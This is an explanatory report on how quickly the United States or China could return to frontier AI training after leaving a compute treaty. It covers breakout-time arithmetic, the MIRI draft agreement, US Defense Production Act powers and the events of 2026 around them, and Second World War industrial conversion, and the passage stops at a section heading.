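# State command over industry and the speed of AI mobilization in the United States and China

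## What has to be rebuilt after a compute treaty ends

A compute treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Training produces a model, such as the ones behind chatbots. Thousands of specialized chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, until the model performs well. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step by a chip. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and the chips are expensive and come from few factories, so governments could plausibly write down and check a cap on compute. Earlier treaties also set numerical caps. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and the START I treaty of 1991 limited nuclear warheads.

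No compute treaty exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft of one, article by article. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. They want the United States and China to lead the agreement.

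Suppose the two countries had signed a treaty like this draft and one or both then left. A state that left, or that cheated while still a member, would attempt a breakout, which is a return to frontier training, meaning training runs about as large as the largest anyone has completed at the time. Breakout time runs from the decision to leave to the end of the first frontier run. It matters long before anyone leaves because it determines how much warning the other side would have. Whether the United States or China could break out faster, and whether government power over industry would decide which, depends first on what is missing on the day the treaty ends.

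### What a frontier run needs

Chips are the largest item. Analysts commonly measure a stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s, made by the American company Nvidia, that would give the same total performance. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion.

An ordinary warehouse lacks the power and cooling to run a hundred thousand H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts, so together they need 70 megawatts steadily for months, not counting the rest of the building. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs cooling equipment of matching size.

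The network connecting the chips may also have to be rebuilt. During training, chips constantly exchange partial results, which requires much faster links than inference (running a finished model) does. Scher and colleagues point out that this difference could be used for control, because chips connected by slow cables could still answer users' questions but could not train large models.

Software divides the work among the chips and restarts it when some of them fail. Few people have run it at this scale. The paper on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 199 authors, and the one on Meta's Llama 3 has 559. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff in total. They also cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget.

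A state that breaks out would still have existing models to build on. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and published the weights of many of them. No treaty can recall those files, and whoever holds them can train the models further at a fraction of the original cost, or use them to write code and prepare data for a successor.

### How long the run itself takes

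The duration of a training run follows from four quantities:

`t_run = C / (N × p × u)`

C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, or arithmetic steps per second. The last term, u, is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents if each chip achieved 40 percent of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s peak. At that rate, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and needs 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds. The run size is illustrative and is about 170 times the compute that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the front of the field in August 2025.

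The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. In their tables, Scher and colleagues assume a lower-precision number format, in which an H100 calculates about twice as fast, and chips running at 50 percent of their peak speed. Under those assumptions, the same run would take about 58 days. Doubling the number of chips would cut the time by somewhat less than half, because a bigger cluster loses more time to communication and breakdowns.

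### The breakout formula and the critical path

The run comes last. Before it, someone has to assemble the chips, the powered building and the team, and much of that work can go on side by side. A simple formula for breakout time is

`T = t_decision + max(t_chips, t_power_and_site, t_team) + t_run`

Here t_decision is the time to turn a leader's decision into orders that companies and agencies act on. The three terms in brackets are the times to obtain the chips, to prepare a site with power, cooling and networking, and to gather the people and their software. Only the longest of the three adds to the project's total time. The decision, that longest step and the run form the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the whole project takes because each must wait for the one before.

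In an invented example, the decision takes one month, the chips six, the site eighteen, the team three and the run five. The total is 24 months, because the chips, site and team are prepared at the same time. If an emergency law halves the wait for chips, the total is still 24 months, because the chips must wait for the site. If the government instead takes six months off the site, the total falls to 18. Further months saved on the site keep reducing the total until the site takes only as long as the chips. Priority at a chip factory can therefore help a great deal when a country is short of chips, but it doesn't help while the country is waiting for a substation.

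The formula simplifies in at least two ways. First, the preparations do not all run in parallel. Technicians cannot test a cluster in a hall without electricity, so a late site also delays some of the work on chips. Second, a state can start training before all its chips arrive. The example run takes about 290 days with 50,000 chips, so if the second 50,000 would arrive more than 145 days after the first, starting at once with half is faster than waiting. Adding the late chips in the middle of the run is faster still.

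### What the MIRI draft would leave in place

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, states would have to report each run beforehand, open the code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. On their assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours. The 145-day example is 500 times over the limit. Because the limit is so far below the capacity of existing clusters, its effectiveness depends on how well inspectors monitor the chips.

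Most of the draft treaty is therefore about hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a declared facility. States would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find and gather such clusters. They would also have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold of 16 comes from the run-time formula, by which 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would stay on site, aided by cameras and power measurements. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

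Under the treaty, owners would keep their chips, and the big data centers could stay in place and keep running older models. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. The governing council, at first just the United States and China, could limit annual production so that no member could stockpile chips to use in breaking out of the treaty.

This arrangement is lenient by design, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it allows a faster breakout. They estimate that scrapping the chips and the factories might lengthen breakout to a decade or more. They prefer to keep the hardware because existing models are useful, and because they expect monitoring and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter delay. How well this works depends on the state of technology when the treaty starts. The draft bans or supervises research into better training methods and more efficient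 chips because the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year, and a few more years at that rate would put dangerous training within reach of clusters too small to find.

### Notice, and what a departing state gives up

Arms-control treaties usually let a member leave, after giving notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defenses, required six months; the United States gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew in June 2002. The Outer Space Treaty and the MIRI draft each require a year.

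If a state with a working cluster started a 145-day training run on the day it gave notice, it would finish after an NPT-style notice period had ended but more than a month before an ABM-style one had. A longer period helps the remaining members only if their inspectors stay on site throughout.

The draft requires more of a departing state than any of these precedents. During the twelve months, the state must move its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment to council-approved places abroad or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards it remains exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and later tested a nuclear weapon despite sanctions.

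Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to ship its best computers abroad just to withdraw lawfully. A state that wanted to race would do better to keep its chips and break the treaty, so under this text a violation is a faster way out than lawful withdrawal. Some of the stronger safeguards that Scher and colleagues mention, but leave out of their draft, address this problem. Each side could install switches to permanently disable the other's clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. A state that broke out would then still have its chips but need to replace them all.

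### Relations between the two governments in 2026

The United States and China are a long way from agreeing to any such text. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The two sides outlined the dialogue at a second summit in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House fact sheet described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The next session was due by November. Neither side had made clear which incidents would count. Shortly before the leaders met again in November, the American broadcaster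 VOA (2026) reported that the mechanism was still not operating.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Xi Jinping called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* in the Chinese state-run Global Times (2026). Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither government has announced any commitment to limit training. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit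 in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Three starting points

Which term of the breakout formula is longest depends largely on the condition in which a treaty would leave the two countries' hardware, and nobody can know that condition without an agreed text. Three cases cover most of the possibilities.

In the first case, the chips are installed and monitored, as in the MIRI draft. The data halls have power, and the chips are running permitted models. A government that breaks out has to remove the inspectors, take the chips away from their paying users, replace any slow cables and reassemble a training team. Breakout time is then close to the time needed to make the decision and complete the training run, so delays of a few weeks in giving orders or bringing rival companies together matter a lot.

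A stricter treaty might require the chips to be put in storage but leave the sites standing. After it ended, crews would have to bring the chips back, install and connect them, and remove any that no longer worked. Rebuilding would also depend heavily on whether the sites had kept their electricity supply. A utility with other customers waiting has good reason to reassign 70 megawatts that nobody is using. If the state let this happen, the sites would no longer have power for the chips.

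If the chips were destroyed or never made, the state must first get them made, and neither country controls the whole supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. China is at a greater disadvantage for now. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under American license is the H200, and Bessent, who has an interest in the claim, told CNBC that China's own chips are "probably many years behind", as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. New sites and power lines may take as long to build as the chips, so either could determine how long rebuilding takes.

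A country can also move from one case to another. AI chips typically last only a few years, so if a treaty held production well below the rate of replacement for a decade, most installed chips would wear out, and both countries would need their factories to replace them.

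## United States powers to direct private industry

In the United States, private companies control almost everything a frontier training run needs, including the chips, the data centers, the manufacture of electrical transformers, and the staff who know how to train large models. A president who wanted to break out of a compute treaty would have to buy from these companies, persuade them or compel them. The main law for compelling them is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. In the breakout formula, the DPA could shorten both the time between a decision and binding orders and the wait for chips and a powered site.

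The Defense Production Act has three titles in force. Title I lets the President put government orders first and allocate scarce goods, and Title III lets him finance new capacity. Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers, including the power to demand information from companies. The act defines national defense broadly, covering military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The definition does not name AI, but an AI training site built for the military would probably qualify.

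### Title I: priority ratings and allocation

A rated order is a purchase contract that carries a priority rating. The President has delegated the power to issue ratings to different departments by subject. The Energy Department handles energy supplies, and the Commerce Department handles most manufactured goods. Commerce lets the Defense Department rate its own purchases. A company cannot rate orders for its own business; it needs a government contract or an agency's authorization.

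The Commerce Department's regulations, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, govern how rated orders are placed and filled. An order must state its rating and a delivery date, and include a statement that the rules bind the supplier. There are two ratings, DO and DX. Suppliers must fill DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before unrated ones. They normally have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must offer the earliest date it can meet. Once it accepts an order, it must delay other customers' work if that is the only way to deliver on time.

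The supplier must also put the same rating on its own orders for the parts and materials it needs, and its subcontractors must do the same, down to a minimum order size. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The act protects companies from damages claims when a rated order makes them late in delivering to other customers.

Allocation goes further than priority because it lets the President decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government used this power in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, and has barely used it since. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President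 must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian supply so badly that it causes "appreciable hardship".

### One rated order, followed down the chain

Suppose the Defense Department wants 100,000 AI chips for a training site and signs a DO-rated contract with an American server maker for 12,500 eight-chip servers. The server maker then sends rated orders to its suppliers for chips, memory, network cards and power supplies. Nvidia has little ground to refuse because it regularly sells such chips. If it can't otherwise deliver on time, it must fill the order with chips it had promised to cloud companies.

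However, Nvidia orders its chips from TSMC rather than making them itself, and an American priority rating has no legal force in Taiwan. Nvidia can ask or pay TSMC to deliver faster, but only as an ordinary commercial customer. The rating can therefore redirect chips that Nvidia already holds or expects to receive, but it does not increase the number that TSMC makes.

Orders for transformers face a different limit, because a priority rating moves an order up the queue without increasing the factory's output. If a hypothetical factory finished four large transformers a month and had 100 on order, a new unrated customer would wait 25 months. A single rated order could take the next suitable place on the line. But if agencies rated 60 of the 100 orders, the last of those would take 15 months, and the 40 unrated customers would wait between 15 and 25 months, including any who had been at the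 front. Rating the factory's purchases of steel and copper would raise output only if shortages of those metals were holding production back.

One training site needs only a few large transformers, so a priority rating on its orders could save it many months. In a program of dozens of sites, the sites would soon compete with each other for transformers, and officials would have to decide which rated orders mattered most.

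### Title III: paying for new capacity

Title III helps companies expand production, which reordering a queue cannot do. Section 301 lets agencies guarantee private loans to companies that supply the national defense, and section 302 lets the government lend to them directly. Section 303 covers purchases, subsidies and purchase commitments, which are promises to buy future output. If the government promised to buy 50 transformers a year for five years, the manufacturer could borrow against that promise to build a second production line.

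The government has also used section 303 to buy shares in companies, although the statute does not expressly mention share purchases. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under that section. The purchase put the department in position to become the company's largest shareholder.

Before using section 303, the President must personally determine that the item is essential to national defense, that industry would not supply it in time without help, and that the chosen form of help is the most practical one. The President must also notify the responsible committees of Congress in writing before making loans or guarantees above $50 million. Spending more than $50 million on one shortfall under section 303 requires an act of Congress. The 100,000 chips in the example would cost about $3 billion, sixty times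 that threshold.

The threshold rarely constrains the President, who can waive these requirements in a declared national emergency or after finding that action is necessary to prevent a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have used the section 303 waiver "with some regularity", including Biden in February 2023 and Trump in April 2026. A president could complete the legal steps of Title III quickly, with one or two signatures, if Congress had already appropriated the money.

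The law also limits Title III incentives to "domestic sources", which means businesses in the United States or Canada and, in certain circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. The government could not, for example, use Title III to help pay for a chip factory in Taiwan.

### What the government did with the act in 2026

Most DPA activity in 2026 concerned energy. In March, Trump signed an executive order that gave Energy Secretary Chris Wright authority to fast-track financial incentives for industry. On April 20, Trump issued a series of energy determinations, including one on natural gas and another that names transformers, transmission lines and conductors as essential to national defense. These determinations were made under section 303, so they allow the government to fund a transformer maker. Requiring that maker to deliver to a particular customer first would take a separate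 Title I rating.

In September another order gave similar powers to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum. An October determination did the same for petroleum production, refining and logistics. The determination waives statutory requirements of section 303 and authorizes the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to make purchases and commitments, according to *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin. For munitions, the administration also invoked a Title VII provision that lets rival firms make voluntary agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

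The money for the energy projects comes from $1 billion that Congress set aside in its July 2025 budget law and that remains available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists the announcements made by late October:

| Project | Amount announced |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | up to $425 million |
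| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | up to $75 million |
| Transmission lines for Appalachian Power in Virginia and West Virginia | up to $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

These announcements total at most $592 million, but they do not show how much the government has paid out. The administration had not given an amount for a fifth project, the expansion of an oil refinery in Tyler, Texas.

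The Appalachian Power project is the closest to what a breakout would need. It should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, enough for four clusters of 100,000 H100s, counting only the power the chips use. Even with federal money, it is a two-year project.

### The threat against Anthropic

The government came closest to using Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) against an AI company in February 2026, but it did not issue an order. The Defense Department's contract with Anthropic barred the use of the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company agreed by that Friday.

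Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, argues that the legal answer depends on exactly what the government demands. If it wanted Claude as Anthropic sells it, but ahead of other customers, Title I would clearly cover the demand. Agencies regularly use ratings this way, including for software.

A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions is a harder case. The government could argue that only the terms of sale change, not the model, and cite the allocation power, which lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language may favor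 the government in this case.

An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would have the weakest legal basis, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, which gives the government one argument for such an order. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, finds no clear statement in the act that companies must accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make, though some federal agencies have taken the opposite view. The Supreme Court has also grown skeptical of sweeping powers that agencies read into ambiguous statutes. Forced retraining might also raise a free-speech problem if courts treat training choices as expression.

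The deadline passed without a DPA order. Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and in March Anthropic sued over the label. How much power Title I gives the government over an AI company therefore remained unsettled.

In a breakout, the government could claim servers and rented computing time first with little legal risk, because companies already sell them. Ordering a company to train a new frontier model, when it does not sell that service, would be closer to the contested cases. Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) also expressly excludes employment contracts. The government can therefore decide which of a laboratory's contracts come first, but it cannot use the DPA to compel the few researchers with experience of such large training runs to work.

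A company facing such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The work could continue during the litigation. The government may not have to issue the order, because a credible threat can change a company's mind. By the time Hegseth made his threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

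### Budget and expiry date

Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for Defense Production Act (DPA) activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2021 pandemic law provided $10 billion of that. For fiscal year 2027, the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

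Agencies cannot spend requested funds until Congress appropriates them. A stopgap law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, funds the government until December 11, 2026. It bars the Defense Department from using those funds to start producing new items or to raise production rates above the 2026 level (Congressional Record, 2026). An emergency program would need its own appropriation or an exception.

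The government also cannot use the DPA Fund, the Treasury account for Title III, to save up for a breakout. By law, the fund can carry over at most $750 million from one year to the next, and any excess returns to the Treasury. At 2025 prices, $750 million would buy about 24,000 H100s.

The powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. Most of the act was due to lapse on September 30, 2026. Trump signed a stopgap law on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that it also extends the defense production authorities. The new expiry date is December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), which the committee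 drafted six days before the Senate vote. The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The authorities were out of force in October and November 2025, and for about ten months in 1990 and 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. A lapse on the day a treaty ended would delay a president, though less than one might expect, because a separate provision in the Selective Service Act lets the President place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses them. That provision does not expire, but it covers only military supplies.

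### The bill to narrow Title I

Congress is considering a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The President may now use Title I where he deems it "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense. The bill would delete "or appropriate" and require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

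The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement as a condition on all of Title I. But the bill adds the requirement to the subsection on controlling the civilian market, so it could also be read as letting a president issue ordinary priority ratings without an emergency. Either way, the requirement would have little effect on breakout time, since a president can declare a national emergency in a day.

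The bill would loosen some limits on Title III and tighten others. It would abolish the waivers, but also the need for an act of Congress above the threshold. It would raise the threshold for notifying Congress to $100 million and let the fund carry over $2 billion. But it would also transfer decisions the President now makes to other officials, who must consult one another, and bar the government from using the act to acquire 15 percent or more of a company's shares.

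It is unclear whether the annual defense authorization bill carries these reforms. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, after adopting a DPA reauthorization through 2031 on the floor, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) also describes a reauthorization and mentions no reform. Members had filed two amendments that would fit this description. Hill (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed changing the DPA's expiry year without changing its powers, while Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed inserting the whole Modernization Act. The defense bill had not reached the Senate floor by late October, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), so neither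 version was law.

### Powers outside the act

The government can also move quickly as a buyer. Other transaction agreements, which the Defense Department uses mainly for research and prototypes, avoid most of the usual procurement rules, and a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. In cases of unusual and compelling urgency, an agency may award a contract without full competition, even to a single company if necessary. It may also let a contractor start before the two sides have settled the price, normally with a limit on how much the agency can pay until they do. With a willing supplier, these methods could get work started within days or weeks.

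The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block transactions in which foreign countries or their nationals have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. These might include a sale of computing capacity to a foreign buyer. The act does not let him order American companies to produce anything. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs because the act did not clearly authorize them.

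The Constitution limits what a president can do without a statute. In April 1952, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In the concurring opinion that later courts have relied on most, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither authorized nor prohibited it, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will. The Defense Production Act (DPA) originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A president who seized a data center on his own authority would therefore have a weak legal case, but he could cite the DPA if he instead issued a rated order for the data center's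 services.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement affects the cost of mobilization more than its speed, because an owner can usually sue for the money afterwards. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government compensate a mine owner for losses during a temporary wartime seizure. Customers whose suppliers must serve the government first have a much weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, and the Court denied compensation to a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel. A cloud company that lost its chips to a rated order could expect to be denied compensation too.

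### Arguments over a broad act

Supporters of a broad DPA regard it as central to building industrial capacity that markets do not supply on their own. A broad law also lets a president act quickly when the country needs goods that Congress could not have foreseen in 1950, such as COVID-19 vaccines or AI servers. Waiting for a new statute would delay the start by weeks or months. Regular use also keeps officials in practice. After the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to manage its DPA work, which may have confused other agencies.

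Critics object that the act distorts markets and is now used for purposes further removed from war. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. Events in 2026 give this some support. Roll Call found that several of the October announcements came in places where Republicans faced competitive elections, and a coal export terminal seems unlikely to relieve a military shortage.

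The critics' point about cost matters less in a breakout than in ordinary times, since a government that had decided to race would accept some waste. Their point about politics may matter more, because Republicans called it overreach when Biden used the act only to make AI companies report on their training, and some Democrats would presumably resist a bigger appropriation for a president they accuse of rewarding allies. The legal powers are broad enough to start a program quickly, but Congress still has to renew them and fund the purchases made under them.

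## How American factories were converted in the Second World War

The Defense Production Act revived powers that Congress had first granted during the Second World War. Franklin Roosevelt's government used them, along with vast sums of public money, to convert the world's largest manufacturing economy to arms production. American factories built about 3,100 aircraft in 1937 and 96,000 in 1944. At its peak in late 1943 and early 1944, the country was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies together, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996), a history from the National Defense University. That peak came two years after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and preparations had started well before the attack.

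### Orders and factories before Pearl Harbor

British and French purchases helped American aircraft makers expand before the United States was buying much. In 1940 Roosevelt called on industry to tool up for 50,000 planes a year. In the second half of that year Congress appropriated $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the Army and Navy had spent in fiscal year 1937. Britain was soon almost out of money, but the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 kept its orders coming by letting Roosevelt supply allies without payment.

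Manufacturers hesitated to build arms plants because consumers were spending again and the United States might never enter the war. Washington first offered them tax relief by letting them write off such plants over five years, under a measure that cleared the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10 in July 1940. The owner of a $10 million plant could deduct $2 million a year from taxable profits, compared with $500,000 on a twenty-year schedule.

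The Defense Plant Corporation went further and took on the risk of ownership. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency created during the Depression, set it up in August 1940. The new corporation paid for factories, kept the title and leased them to companies, often with an option to buy after the war. If the orders stopped, a company could leave the government with the empty factory. Gropman writes that after Pearl Harbor the government funded most factory construction, which Roosevelt could not have persuaded Congress to approve in 1940.

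The emphasis on new plants delayed weapons production. Germany used its materials to get more arms out of existing factories, while the United States first spent money and steel on building new ones. American arms output was therefore modest in 1941 and enormous in 1943.

The government began restricting civilian goods before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In March 1941 it ordered aluminum producers to serve defense customers first. In October it stopped nonessential construction and banned copper from almost all civilian products. But five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of the year, so the economy had plenty of room to expand.

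### The end of civilian car production

Roosevelt created the War Production Board on January 16, 1942, and put Donald Nelson, an executive at the retailer Sears, in charge. The board could requisition property, decide who received scarce materials and compel any producer to accept war orders. One of Nelson's first orders ended civilian car production, and the last car left the line on February 10.

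Leon Henderson, who ran the price-control office, had tried to cut car production in July 1941. Industrialists at another agency disputed his authority, and Roosevelt gave them the job. The first reduction took effect at the end of November. Much of the delay of nearly seven months between Henderson's attempt and the last car was political.

Closing the car lines freed factory space, metal, rubber and more than 500,000 workers who knew mass production. Companies could remove the equipment that made only car parts, keep the general-purpose lathes, presses and milling machines, and add what the new product required. When officials surveyed industry in 1941, they found that the worst shortage was of machine tools, and toolmakers raised their output more than sixfold during the war. Car companies made more than half of American aircraft engines and 80 percent of tanks and tank parts. Smaller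 manufacturers converted too. International Silver, which had made tableware, was making surgical instruments, automatic rifles and gasoline bombs by the end of the war.

Nelson had less control in practice than on paper. In the spring of 1942 he let the Army and Navy go on placing their own contracts, and they ordered too much. The War Department built more plants than it needed, and some locomotive factories switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. Agencies took their quarrels to Roosevelt until May 1943, when he created the Office of War Mobilization and backed its director's authority to settle them. The government had taken almost four years from the first planning board in August 1939 to put someone effectively in charge.

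### How priority ratings lost their value

The government first directed production through priority ratings much like today's. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996), a study of wartime controls, describes how the ratings became inflated. An official who gave every contract the top rating, A-1, could not be blamed if one ran late. Contractors had the same reason to choose A-1 when they rated their own orders for parts.

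Once most orders carried the top rating, A-1, it no longer separated urgent work from the rest. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added AA and AAA above those.

Adding more grades could not change the fact that agencies had ordered more than industry could supply. The military also had little idea of its total needs. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that a four-million-man army would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real requirement was nearly a million tons. And getting all its steel for aircraft engines did not help a factory if there was too little aluminum for the airframes.

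The War Production Board's first replacement system was the Production Requirements Plan. The board asked individual manufacturers to report their contracts and stocks, and would then decide how much of each material they could buy. It never had enough staff to do this well.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Nelson's board announced a simpler scheme on November 2, 1942. The Controlled Materials Plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum, on the theory that whoever received the metal would determine what got built. Each quarter it worked in four steps:

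1. Contractors listed the metal needed for one unit of each product, and the military services and other claimant agencies added up the requirements of their programs.
2. The board compared the totals with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agencies cut their programs to fit and divided the metal among their main contractors, who passed shares down to subcontractors.
4. Each share carried a number that worked like a ration ticket, and the mills filled orders that had one.

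The plan started partial operation on April 1, 1943, and became mandatory on July 1. By August it covered fourteen claimant agencies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). The agencies requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel for the fourth quarter, 27.5 percent more than the expected supply. The board allotted 16.9 million, still about 10 percent more than that supply.

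Many historians credit the plan with rescuing war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway claimed in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and annual munitions output did nearly double between 1942 and 1943. But Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly data that output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became mandatory. Statistical tests for changes in trend show that the main acceleration came in January 1942, long before the plan, and the slowdown in late 1943 or early 1944. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum in October, so the shortages the plan was meant to manage were already easing.

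Landon-Lane and Rockoff provide strong evidence against the claim that the plan caused the surge. Their evidence on whether the plan sent metal to the right programs is weaker, because an index of total munitions would be much the same if steel had gone to surplus tanks instead of landing craft. They think the early delay was mostly the time needed to build factories, which no allocation scheme could remove.

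### Willow Run from farmland to a bomber an hour

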